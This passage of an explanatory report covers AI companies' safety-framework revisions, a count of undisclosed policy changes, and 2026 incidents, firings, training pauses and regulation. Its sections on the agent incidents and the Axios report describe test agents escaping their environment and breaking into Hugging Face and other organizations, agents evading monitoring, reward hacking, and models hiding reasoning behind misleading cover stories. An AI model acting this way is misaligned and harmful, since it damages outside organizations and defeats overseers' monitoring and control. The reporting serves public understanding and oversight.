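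Williams and Freund describe several other ways the policy was weakened. Anthropic had committed to protecting more capable future models against theft by state-backed attackers, but this is now an industry recommendation. It had specified safeguards for two levels beyond its current models and now does so for only one. It had also promised that once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, it would make a detailed case that the risks were acceptable. The new policy drops that promise and sets a much higher threshold for AI research, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. It also drops nuclear and radiological risks without giving a reason.

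In return, Anthropic introduced two kinds of public document. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which Anthropic describes as ambitious but not "hard commitments". Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from Anthropic's public models and explain why it has continued to develop and release them. They also cover internal models that could pose significant additional risks, which is valuable because a company may use a model internally for months before publishing a system card. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if it could do so at similar cost.

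### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful company stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections "set the pace". Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

A second argument is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to find that a model had crossed a threshold, because it would then have had to provide very costly safeguards or even stop. Any company that applies strict rules to itself faces this problem, but it is also an argument for letting someone else decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

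In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle and says the revision broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Some of those decisions are hard to reverse. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of those promises, for example, cannot easily get back the years spent there.

Williams and Freund were also critical at first but became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they note that the escape clause had always made the pledge conditional. In their view, Anthropic could keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option, partly because using the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They also stress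 that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

Their defense is persuasive about honesty but less so about timing, because Anthropic gave up the general pledge before any competitor had forced the choice. OpenAI's clause has weaknesses, but it applies only after OpenAI has confirmed that a competitor has acted. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards that it could lower, whereas it now begins with weaker ones that it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it is clearly ahead. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use this change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

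They also point out that Anthropic could have made more commitments that didn't depend on anyone else, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to the Roadmap's goals or getting board approval for very capable models. The new documents mostly rely on Anthropic's own account of itself, since outside review is required only in narrow circumstances.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met two of its Roadmap goals by launching several experimental security projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Launching projects is a fairly easy goal, but Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves. Later that month, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, the power to request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, which partly answers the complaint about self-reporting. Companies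 can also pause without a standing pledge to do so, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did later in 2026.

### Counting the changes companies do not announce

Most people learned about these revisions from the companies' own announcements or from journalists who had read them. Few compared the documents line by line. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that tracks whether AI companies keep their published promises, does this in its AI Policy Watchtower, which Zhu describes as a log of edits to the companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. Readers can use such a log to find a change to a particular sentence, but not to tell how common unannounced changes are, because it doesn't compare them with the number of announced ones.

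Zhu collected 43 files containing the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, along with any explanations the companies had published for their revisions. Seven of the companies had released more than one version. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, looking for material changes. A change is material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds them, what they must disclose, or what happens as a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is therefore material, but rewording a sentence without changing its force is not.

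Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn about each change. There were three possible answers:

- **Announced.** Meta wrote in 2026 that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- **Partly announced.** Microsoft wrote that it was adjusting how often it updates its framework, without mentioning that it had reduced its reviews from every six months to every twelve.
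- **Silent.** In 2023 OpenAI had promised to continue giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. In 2025 it kept only an optional form of outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its change log covers this.

The strict rate counts both silent and partly announced changes as undisclosed, while the lenient rate counts only the silent ones. Suppose a company makes 20 material changes, announces 7, partly announces 7 and says nothing about 6. The strict rate is (7 + 6) / 20, or 65%. The lenient rate is 6 / 20, or 30%.

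The real figures are almost the same. Companies published some explanation for eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes. Of these, 64% were undisclosed on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Weakened or removed, among changes to existing commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
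| OpenAI, April 2025 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Naver (South Korea), July 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

xAI made the other four revisions and explained none of them. They contained 88 material changes. Counting these as undisclosed would raise the strict rate to about 71%.

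Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them, including a few that companies moved to other documents. The revisions also added 173 new commitments. Counting those, the share falls to a little under half of all material changes.

Companies were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict reading, they did not disclose 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were about 33% and 30%. Companies therefore mentioned both kinds of change about equally often, but were vaguer about the weakenings.

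A longer explanation did not seem to make undisclosed changes much less common. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and discussed the loss of the pause pledge at length, but Anthropic never mentioned that it had stopped keeping a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Explanations that listed more separate changes tended to leave fewer undisclosed, though eight revisions are too few to be sure.

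By late March 2025, Meta had replaced the file containing its framework with an edited one under the same version number. It had deleted the words "match or" from the description of which models the framework covers, so models that only equaled the best existing ones were no longer covered.

### How far to trust the figures

Zhu wrote the coding rules, had a hypothesis about the result, and settled the disputed cases. No other person coded the changes independently. Versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped with the first round of coding and carried out the later checks. Anthropic's rates are close to the average, so there is no obvious sign of favoritism, but human coders or another company's model would be a better check.

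The models agreed closely on whether a change was material and whether it weakened a commitment, but much less on whether the company had announced it. On a sample of fifty commitments, two additional models scored about 0.6 for agreement with Zhu's final answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Most disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partly announced. Using the additional models' answers would lower the strict rate for that sample from 58% to 52% or 55%.

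The lenient rate is less stable than the strict one. It fell from 53% to about 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases and reclassified many silent changes as partly announced, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. "Roughly two-thirds were not fully announced" is therefore a safer summary than "three in ten were not mentioned at all".

The rates also depend on how finely the changes are counted. If a company writes that it has relaxed "several security requirements", that one sentence can cover five changes, and all five may count as only partly announced. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of individual commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

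The headline rates also exclude five Anthropic revisions for which the company published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every change. The rate of undisclosed changes for these revisions is zero by definition. Zhu checked one of them, from April 2026, and found that Anthropic had marked all five material changes. On the strict reading, the company's written notes alone would have left two of those changes undisclosed. A redline is excellent evidence for a patient reader, but it does not show which edits matter or weaken the policy.

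Companies may leave changes undisclosed without meaning to conceal them. The people who write a change log may describe the themes they had in mind and overlook individual sentences. That would explain the omissions, but not why companies are vaguer about weakenings. Zhu finds this pattern more consistent with organizations that advertise what they add and talk less about what they loosen, but does not claim that anyone did this on purpose. There are no comparable figures for other industries, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusual.

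### Whether criticism led to fuller announcements

There is little sign that disclosure improved after California began requiring developers to justify material changes to their frameworks. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before 2026 and 67% for the five completed afterward, when the requirement was in effect. These are too few revisions to show that disclosure got worse.

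The evidence from individual companies is mixed. OpenAI's revision was widely criticized, but Zhu's collection has no later version of the Preparedness Framework to compare it with. Anthropic published redlines for all four updates that followed version 3.0, but these may not have been a response to its critics, since it had already published one in May 2025, nine months before the controversy. It did not publish one for version 3.0 itself. A redline of such a thorough rewrite would have been hard to read, but outsiders needed one most for that revision.

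Google DeepMind is the company most likely to have improved. Its September 2025 announcement named only three changes. In December, the researchers who had scored twelve companies' frameworks complained that without change logs, outsiders could not tell whether a company was adapting its policy or weakening it. Google included a list of changes in the next version of its framework, in April 2026, and its strict rate fell from 75% to 48%. California's new law could explain this just as well as the complaint. Google fully announced eight of its ten strengthenings but, in a familiar pattern, none of its six weakenings.

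xAI is the clearest case against an effect. It began publishing model cards in August 2025, after public criticism. But it has revised its framework three times since then, starting that same month, and has not explained any of those revisions. A missing model card is easy to notice on launch day. A missing change log is noticeable only to people who still have the old version.

Zhu proposes legally requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This seems a modest requirement, because a company's own staff made the changes and are best placed to list them.

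### Whether strict promises invite retreat

Anthropic made the firmest promise to pause and then withdrew it, which may suggest that strict promises don't last. Zhu's evidence partly supports this, since companies often removed exact numbers from their thresholds. Google DeepMind once defined a danger level for AI research as progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from its 2020–2024 rate. It later changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and said it had sharpened its definitions. In June 2026 xAI removed a numerical limit on how often a model may give dishonest answers in one of its tests and added a general statement about assessing whether risks are acceptable in its place.

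But this evidence is biased toward strict promises, because a retreat from a vague one is hard to see. A company that promises to "consider" outside testing and then does none has no need to edit its framework. Also, the wording of a commitment that already says "must" can only get weaker, which may account for some of the 75%.

A strict promise can also do some good before a company withdraws it. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections took a great deal of work, and the company counts the pressure its old policy put on staff among that policy's successes. It kept those protections when it dropped the pledge to pause. It might have had fewer of them if its 2023 policy had promised only its best efforts.

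Promises are probably most likely to last if a company can keep them whatever its competitors do, as with the minimum staffing that Williams and Freund suggest. Even then, outsiders need to be able to measure the result, which they could not do with OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power.

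## The 2026 agent incidents, resignations and pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Agents are AI systems that can work on a task for long periods without supervision. These agents were looking for information that would help with their task.

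OpenAI had not released the models behind the attack, so a longer wait before launch would not have prevented it. Most earlier complaints, from Jan Leike's remark about "shiny products" to the lawsuits over GPT-4o, were about products released too soon. After July, critics also asked whether companies could safely train and test their most capable models in private.

### How the incidents became public

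Hugging Face disclosed the break-in to its systems on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI acknowledged its role later that month.

OpenAI's report came out on 26 August, along with reports by two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) says OpenAI had let both groups examine internal records about the attack. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It could not have established that by testing the model alone, because the evidence was in OpenAI's records.

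Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed similar incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic said that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident. Its first announcement came within weeks of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have searched its records because of OpenAI's incident, or it may have already known about the breaches and decided that staying silent had become riskier.

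Some facts, such as those about an Australian health portal, came out through the press or a government rather than the companies' announcements. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A private notice lets the affected organization protect itself, but other people learn of the incident only if the developer or the organization makes it public.

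METR and Redwood published more findings on 22 October, from a pilot review earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it had in use, but the two groups said they had not verified this. That caveat is useful to outsiders because a company's own report would probably have mentioned only the fixes.

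### The staff letter and two resignations

More than 1,100 staff signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", while thirteen people had signed the June 2024 letter asking for a right to warn the public. The comparison is rough because the letters asked for different things, and signing takes less courage when many others have already signed. But the newer letter also had about three times as many signatories as Glass.ai's estimate of the full-time safety staff at four leading developers. Even if that estimate was too low, worry about the pace of development had probably spread well beyond the safety teams.

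Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September and warned that AI could kill all humans. KJZZ reports that the attack on Hugging Face contributed to his resignation, which drew attention from lawmakers and others outside the field. OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack, and Coxon worked for a competitor, so his decision is hard to explain as a grievance against OpenAI. According to NDTV, he left before his equity had vested. This makes it more likely that he meant what he said, though it doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

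David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, summarized in The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He wrote that as OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next", it does not take the care he believes is necessary. In three and a half years at the company, he had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches.

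Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment. He argued that advanced AI now needs safeguards more like those of nuclear power and aviation. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* describes the same appeal, for experts from those industries to help ensure that no single human error or machine failure leads to tragedy.

This would reverse the order of the work. Under iterative deployment, a developer releases a system it believes to be safe enough and learns from what goes wrong. Under Robinson's approach, it would first work out how the system could fail and add enough independent safeguards that no single failure could cause a disaster. That approach is slower and more expensive, and it assumes that engineers understand the system well enough to list its likely failures. Robinson warned that AI's capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' understanding of alignment.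 If he is right, developers can't yet safeguard AI the way engineers safeguard a reactor, and they would have to wait or accept the risk.

Iterative deployment depends on the first serious failure being small enough to survive and visible enough to notice. In July, OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to connect it with its own agents. OpenAI could fairly answer that aviation also became safe partly by studying its accidents, though an airline can ground a type of aircraft after one crash.

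The company replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It had done both by then. Its reply did not cover Robinson's complaint, which was about the usual level of care between such pauses. He had seen a dozen launches from the inside, so his account deserves more weight than most outside criticism, even though he gave it after deciding to leave.

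### Three dismissed researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's leadership, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. They urged the company to keep working with outside researchers, to preserve people's ability to monitor what models are doing, and to let its safety staff talk openly with colleagues elsewhere.

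The second request concerns a monitoring method that many developers rely on. Advanced models often write out their reasoning before they act, and a person or another model can read it and catch a plan to break the rules. The method fails if the model stops writing out its reasoning or writes something misleading. Korbak said he had been raising concerns about this for months and believed that was why OpenAI had fired him.

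OpenAI's research leaders explained the firings the next day in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in their letter, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They agreed with the letter about monitoring, which they said needed a commitment from the whole industry. They also said OpenAI was completing contracts with outside safety assessors.

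The researchers gave more detail about what OpenAI told them. Korbak wrote that the company told him verbally that the problem was how he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that he had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation, so talking to METR was his job. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Scripps News) reports that, according to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

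Outsiders can't settle this because OpenAI says it keeps employment matters private, which protects former staff as well as the company but prevents anyone from checking the evidence. The researchers can report what OpenAI told them but can only guess at its motives. Both sides may be describing the same events, since a message to METR could have broken a rule on sensitive information and also been a sincere attempt to help METR investigate.

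The effect on other staff does not depend much on OpenAI's motives. Someone who works with an outside evaluator has to decide every day how much to share. If colleagues lose their jobs over such decisions and never learn which message was the problem, the safest choice is to share less. Wang wrote that this was the lesson for everyone still at the company. She also said that the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out in suspicious circumstances. She may have meant the two researchers OpenAI fired in April 2024 over alleged leaks.

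Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. It is mildly reassuring that METR and Redwood still published their critical review two weeks later, but they had done that work before the dismissals, so the review is little evidence of what OpenAI will let them see next. The new contracts with outside assessors will be better evidence, especially if they specify what the assessors may examine and publish.

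Former OpenAI employees were freer to speak in 2026 than in 2024, when the company's exit agreements kept many of them quiet. In 2026 three dismissed researchers criticized the company under their own names within about a week. OpenAI disputed what they said, but there is no sign that it used an exit agreement to stop them.

### The pauses and the shelved model

Between August and November, OpenAI and Anthropic announced several costly interruptions to their work.

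| Announced in 2026 | What the company did | Its stated reason | Length | Whether work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI paused the training that prepares its latest models for release | An unreleased model had escaped its test environment | Two weeks; the largest planned training run waited until 28 August | Yes |
| 31 August | Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments | Stricter safety rules | Several weeks | Anthropic called its suspension of some tests temporary |
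| By 25 September | OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access | 11 days | Yes, on 1 October |
| 28 September | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | The model "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorized behavior | No end date given | A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November |
| 24 November | Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model | More time for security | Not given | Not stated |

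Along with the August pause, OpenAI moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Leike had asked for this in 2024, although OpenAI's critics would want to know how much computing power it moved and for how long.

OpenAI said of the September pause that it had contained the incident and then sent teams of AI agents to try to break out of its restricted research environments. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws, and some agents reached the live internet. OpenAI said none of the routes would have let agents easily reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors. It repaired the flaws, restricted network access further and improved its ability to shut agents down.

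Eleven days is a short time for so much work, and METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes for the weaknesses they had found separately. Still, OpenAI's account describes a real change in safety practice, and the company disclosed failures that competitors and critics could use against it. One was a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other companies use, so the exercise also helped people outside OpenAI.

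Anthropic described its measures in less detail. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that in November the company described stricter evaluation rules, including a temporary suspension of some tests that gave models internet access. This may be the same step Anthropic announced in August, which would make it a direct response to the breaches during tests that it disclosed in July.

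The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was the only one in the table to stop a planned public release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. Customers want an agent that keeps trying when its first attempt fails, but the same persistence may lead it to continue past a limit it should respect.

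Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use and for developers to build into other products. The model's low rate of reward hacking in Gray Swan's tests fits OpenAI's claim that it used the delay to meet its own standard. But this kind of cheating is only one form of unauthorized behavior, and no comparable rate is public for GPT-6.1 Astra.

In a document of 18 November, OpenAI cited the pauses and the delay as evidence that its safety requirements affected its schedule. According to the business outlet Inc. Russia, OpenAI had also introduced a system called Control Room, which tracks the computing jobs that models run inside the company and can quickly stop them. By then, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a general promise to pause in its safety framework, Anthropic having withdrawn its own in February. Each company could therefore decide when to pause and resume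 without needing outside approval.

### Incident, test result or criticism

Incidents best explain the two training pauses. The September pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, so it began on 20 September, the day of the incident that OpenAI gave as the reason. Critics alone can't have caused a decision that fast, but they may have influenced its scale. OpenAI could have stopped only the training run in which the incident happened, but it also paused other work on its most capable models, while politicians and its own staff were watching closely.

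The Associated Press's September report, however, connected the pause with incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI had disclosed those incidents only hours before news of the pause. On that account, incidents still caused the pause, but a government had more reason to press the company about the probing than about a training run that briefly reached the internet.

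The August pause is harder to assign to one cause. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face attack. On 7 August, it said that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattack capability, and on 18 August it announced the pause. The incident and the test result each gave it a good reason to stop. Coxon's resignation and Robinson's essay came later, so they could not have influenced the decision. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, which is not what critics of fast launches would most obviously have wanted.

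An internal test result seems to have been the main reason for the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, but even here the causes overlap. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), an Associated Press story, attributes the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers. Somebody still has to argue that a test result is bad enough to stop a launch, and researchers may find it easier to win that argument when more than a thousand of their peers have called for caution and the chief executive is about to meet the president. OpenAI confirmed the delay the day before AI executives met Donald Trump in Washington.

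Public pressure better explains why OpenAI disclosed its decisions than why it made them. The Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI had held the model back, and the company gave its reasons the same day. Without the report, it might have said nothing, because few people would have noticed that a version they had never been promised was missing. The Journal also broke the news of the firings, before the researchers and OpenAI gave their competing explanations.

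The dates rule out the simple explanation that OpenAI paused because critics had demanded it. Two years of complaints by former staff may still have influenced what managers regarded as a proper response to a serious incident. Nobody can test that by comparing dates, and a company has little reason to admit it.

### The Axios report

On 24 November, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some thought the companies could solve the problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models altogether.

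The sources said that more capable models get better at reward hacking, which can include getting around their safeguards. They also said that the most advanced models show less of their reasoning, and that some hide it entirely or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If this is true, it supports the concern Korbak had raised publicly six weeks earlier.

Two dozen sources are a lot for a story of this kind, and they came from two competing companies. But they were anonymous, and Mills describes some people in the debate as outsiders, so it is unclear how many sources were employees who had worked with the models. A claim that "many" employees hold a view is also hard to check in companies with thousands of staff. Inc. Russia pointed out that outsiders could not judge how serious the danger was because the developers keep the models' characteristics secret.

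Neither company denied the account. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the hardest safety work was still ahead and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". Some employees feared that the companies would choose profit over safety, and told Axios that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks.

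One proposal was to keep the most capable models inside the companies and let outsiders benefit through more limited products. That would answer the complaint about hasty launches, but as Anthropic pointed out, "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI had not released. An internal model may also do more damage than a public one if staff give it access to the company's own systems.

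The proposal could also make secrecy worse, because a model that never launches may never get a system card. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some internal models, but other companies would need something similar. Otherwise the public would know least about the most dangerous systems, and staff who wanted to warn people would have to rely on anonymous interviews.

The companies were still releasing models. OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra and a related model, GPT-6.2 Sol, a week before the story, and added a conversational version of Sol to ChatGPT the day before it. Exame distinguishes these releases from the unreleased systems that employees were arguing about, but both are relevant to whether companies are slowing down.

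Politicians reacted quickly. Representative Greg Casar of Texas said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Senator Brian Schatz, who led the senators questioning Sam Altman in July 2024, called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the following year. Sworn testimony and any internal records produced through California's lawsuit or the federal inquiry would be better evidence than anonymous interviews.

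### Anthropic's share price

Anthropic's shares fell sharply on the day the Axios story appeared, five days after the company went public. *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) reports that they dropped as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91, below the IPO price of $83. The timing alone does not show that investors sold because of what Anthropic's employees said.

The evidence does not support that. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) says the cause was not immediately clear. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* cited an overpriced listing and the risk of a slowdown in building data centers. The article also mentions rising interest rates, a wider fall in technology shares, cheaper competitors and possible further sales by insiders. A filing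 late on 23 November had shown that chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei had each sold shares worth more than $280 million. None of these explanations involves the Axios story.

Roughly four-fifths of the fall from the opening price on 19 November to Tuesday's close had also happened by the end of Monday. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at about $87 on Monday, 23 November. On Tuesday, they recovered much of the day's loss while the story was still spreading.

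The story may have had some effect, since investors have reason to worry about a company that might never sell its best models. Economists would normally test this by comparing Anthropic with a similar company that the story did not mention, but Anthropic was the first frontier developer to list its shares, so there was no close match. A single day's trading, in a week when so much else was happening, can't show that investors were putting pressure on the company over safety.

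### Publicity, regulation and liability

Some people doubt the warnings and have treated them as publicity or a bid for regulation. They include Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, and Steve Eisman, an investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. This suspicion goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI withheld GPT-2.

It is reasonable to suspect that a company's warnings about AI serve its own interests. Calling its model dangerously powerful may impress customers and investors. Strict rules could also hurt smaller competitors more, because large companies can afford lawyers and safety teams. Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" in its stock-market prospectus, but this may show legal caution more than salesmanship. Companies use prospectuses to warn investors about what could go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

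The argument about regulation also depends on which rules a company supports. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic proposed a safety bill that would apply only after 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A threshold that high would do little to keep small competitors out of the market. It fits better with a different criticism, that companies ask for regulation in general but prefer rules that rarely affect them.

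Neither motive explains what the employees did very well. Coxon gave up equity, and anonymous sources get no publicity. Employees who own shares could profit if people believed their company had an extraordinarily powerful model, but much less if they also convinced people that the company could never sell it. The attack on Hugging Face is even harder to dismiss as marketing, because Hugging Face reported it before OpenAI knew it was responsible.

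Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the fears a distraction. He argued that developers already have strong reasons to be careful, because they would face "incredible" civil and criminal liability for harm caused by their models. If the models did prove unsafe, he said, "we have to shut the labs down". Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train their models, so it would lose business if they slowed down, but his argument should still be judged on its merits.

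Liability works best when the harm is limited, someone can identify the victim, and the company can pay. A break-in at another company fits these conditions fairly well, and OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organizations may have given some of them reason to seek legal advice. Liability works much less well for the disasters that Coxon and Robinson fear. A company can't pay for more damage than it is worth, and compensation after a catastrophe would come too late. Huang's remedy also requires someone to discover that a model is unsafe before it does serious harm. At present, the people who discover this would mostly be inside the company that has the most to lose by shutting down.

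Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown. In September, he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra partly supports his view, because OpenAI also held back a model without any agreement among competitors. Individual delays may be enough if each company can judge its own models well and absorb the losses from waiting. The employees who spoke to Axios doubted that their executives would keep accepting those losses as they grew.

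### OpenAI's proposal for a common limit

Two days before the Axios story, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that the industry agree on where to stop. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) also published internal measurements that the company had kept secret, and acknowledged that they would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. This was a notable change from the company's secrecy about GPT-4 in 2023.

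The measurements concern pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. To test it, OpenAI gives the model text it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N]

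Here N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A lower result means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would score 0.69.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At scores below 0.8, OpenAI saw major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity, and a model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing mathematical questions one after another. Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but says OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

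He proposed that developers agree not to pass a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Once they reached a milestone, such as a replacement for today's monitoring of written reasoning, they could agree on the next limit. He also warned that AI-driven research could bring rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which would leave little time to negotiate.

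A limit of this kind has an advantage over many existing thresholds because developers can measure perplexity during training, whereas they often discover a dangerous ability only after the model has it. But the measure has serious gaps, as thezvi pointed out on 30 November in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Companies split text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity also doesn't reflect anything a company does after pretraining. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, although it came out almost three years later and could do far more. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress, which is presumably why Pachocki wants to include other measurements.

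The disclosure won praise from people who often criticize the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, thanked the company for sharing the information and said this was "more than Anthropic did". Ajeya Cotra of METR was also glad OpenAI had published it. Altman called the post the company's most important publication in some time and said a discussion of perplexity could support the standards developers had promised the White House they would create.

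OpenAI did not promise to observe a limit alone. Its proposal, like Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, depends on competitors accepting it too. In late November, Inc. Russia noted that no binding agreement covered the whole industry. OpenAI had published its measurements, but at the start of December it was still free to train past any limit it had in mind.

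## When safety statements became legally enforceable

OpenAI could ignore the limit it proposed in November 2026 because it had not promised to observe one. For years, developers were almost as free to ignore the safety frameworks they had promised to follow. A company that broke its framework risked criticism and perhaps a few resignations, but no law specifically required it to comply.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks and allows the state's attorney general to sue them if they don't. In September, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times. In November the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI but relied mainly on older laws that were not written for AI.

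### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 is the successor to SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and they produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. SB 53 follows that report, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described it as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047.

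*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. The law therefore lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence behind those practices, so that the government can check it and write better rules later.

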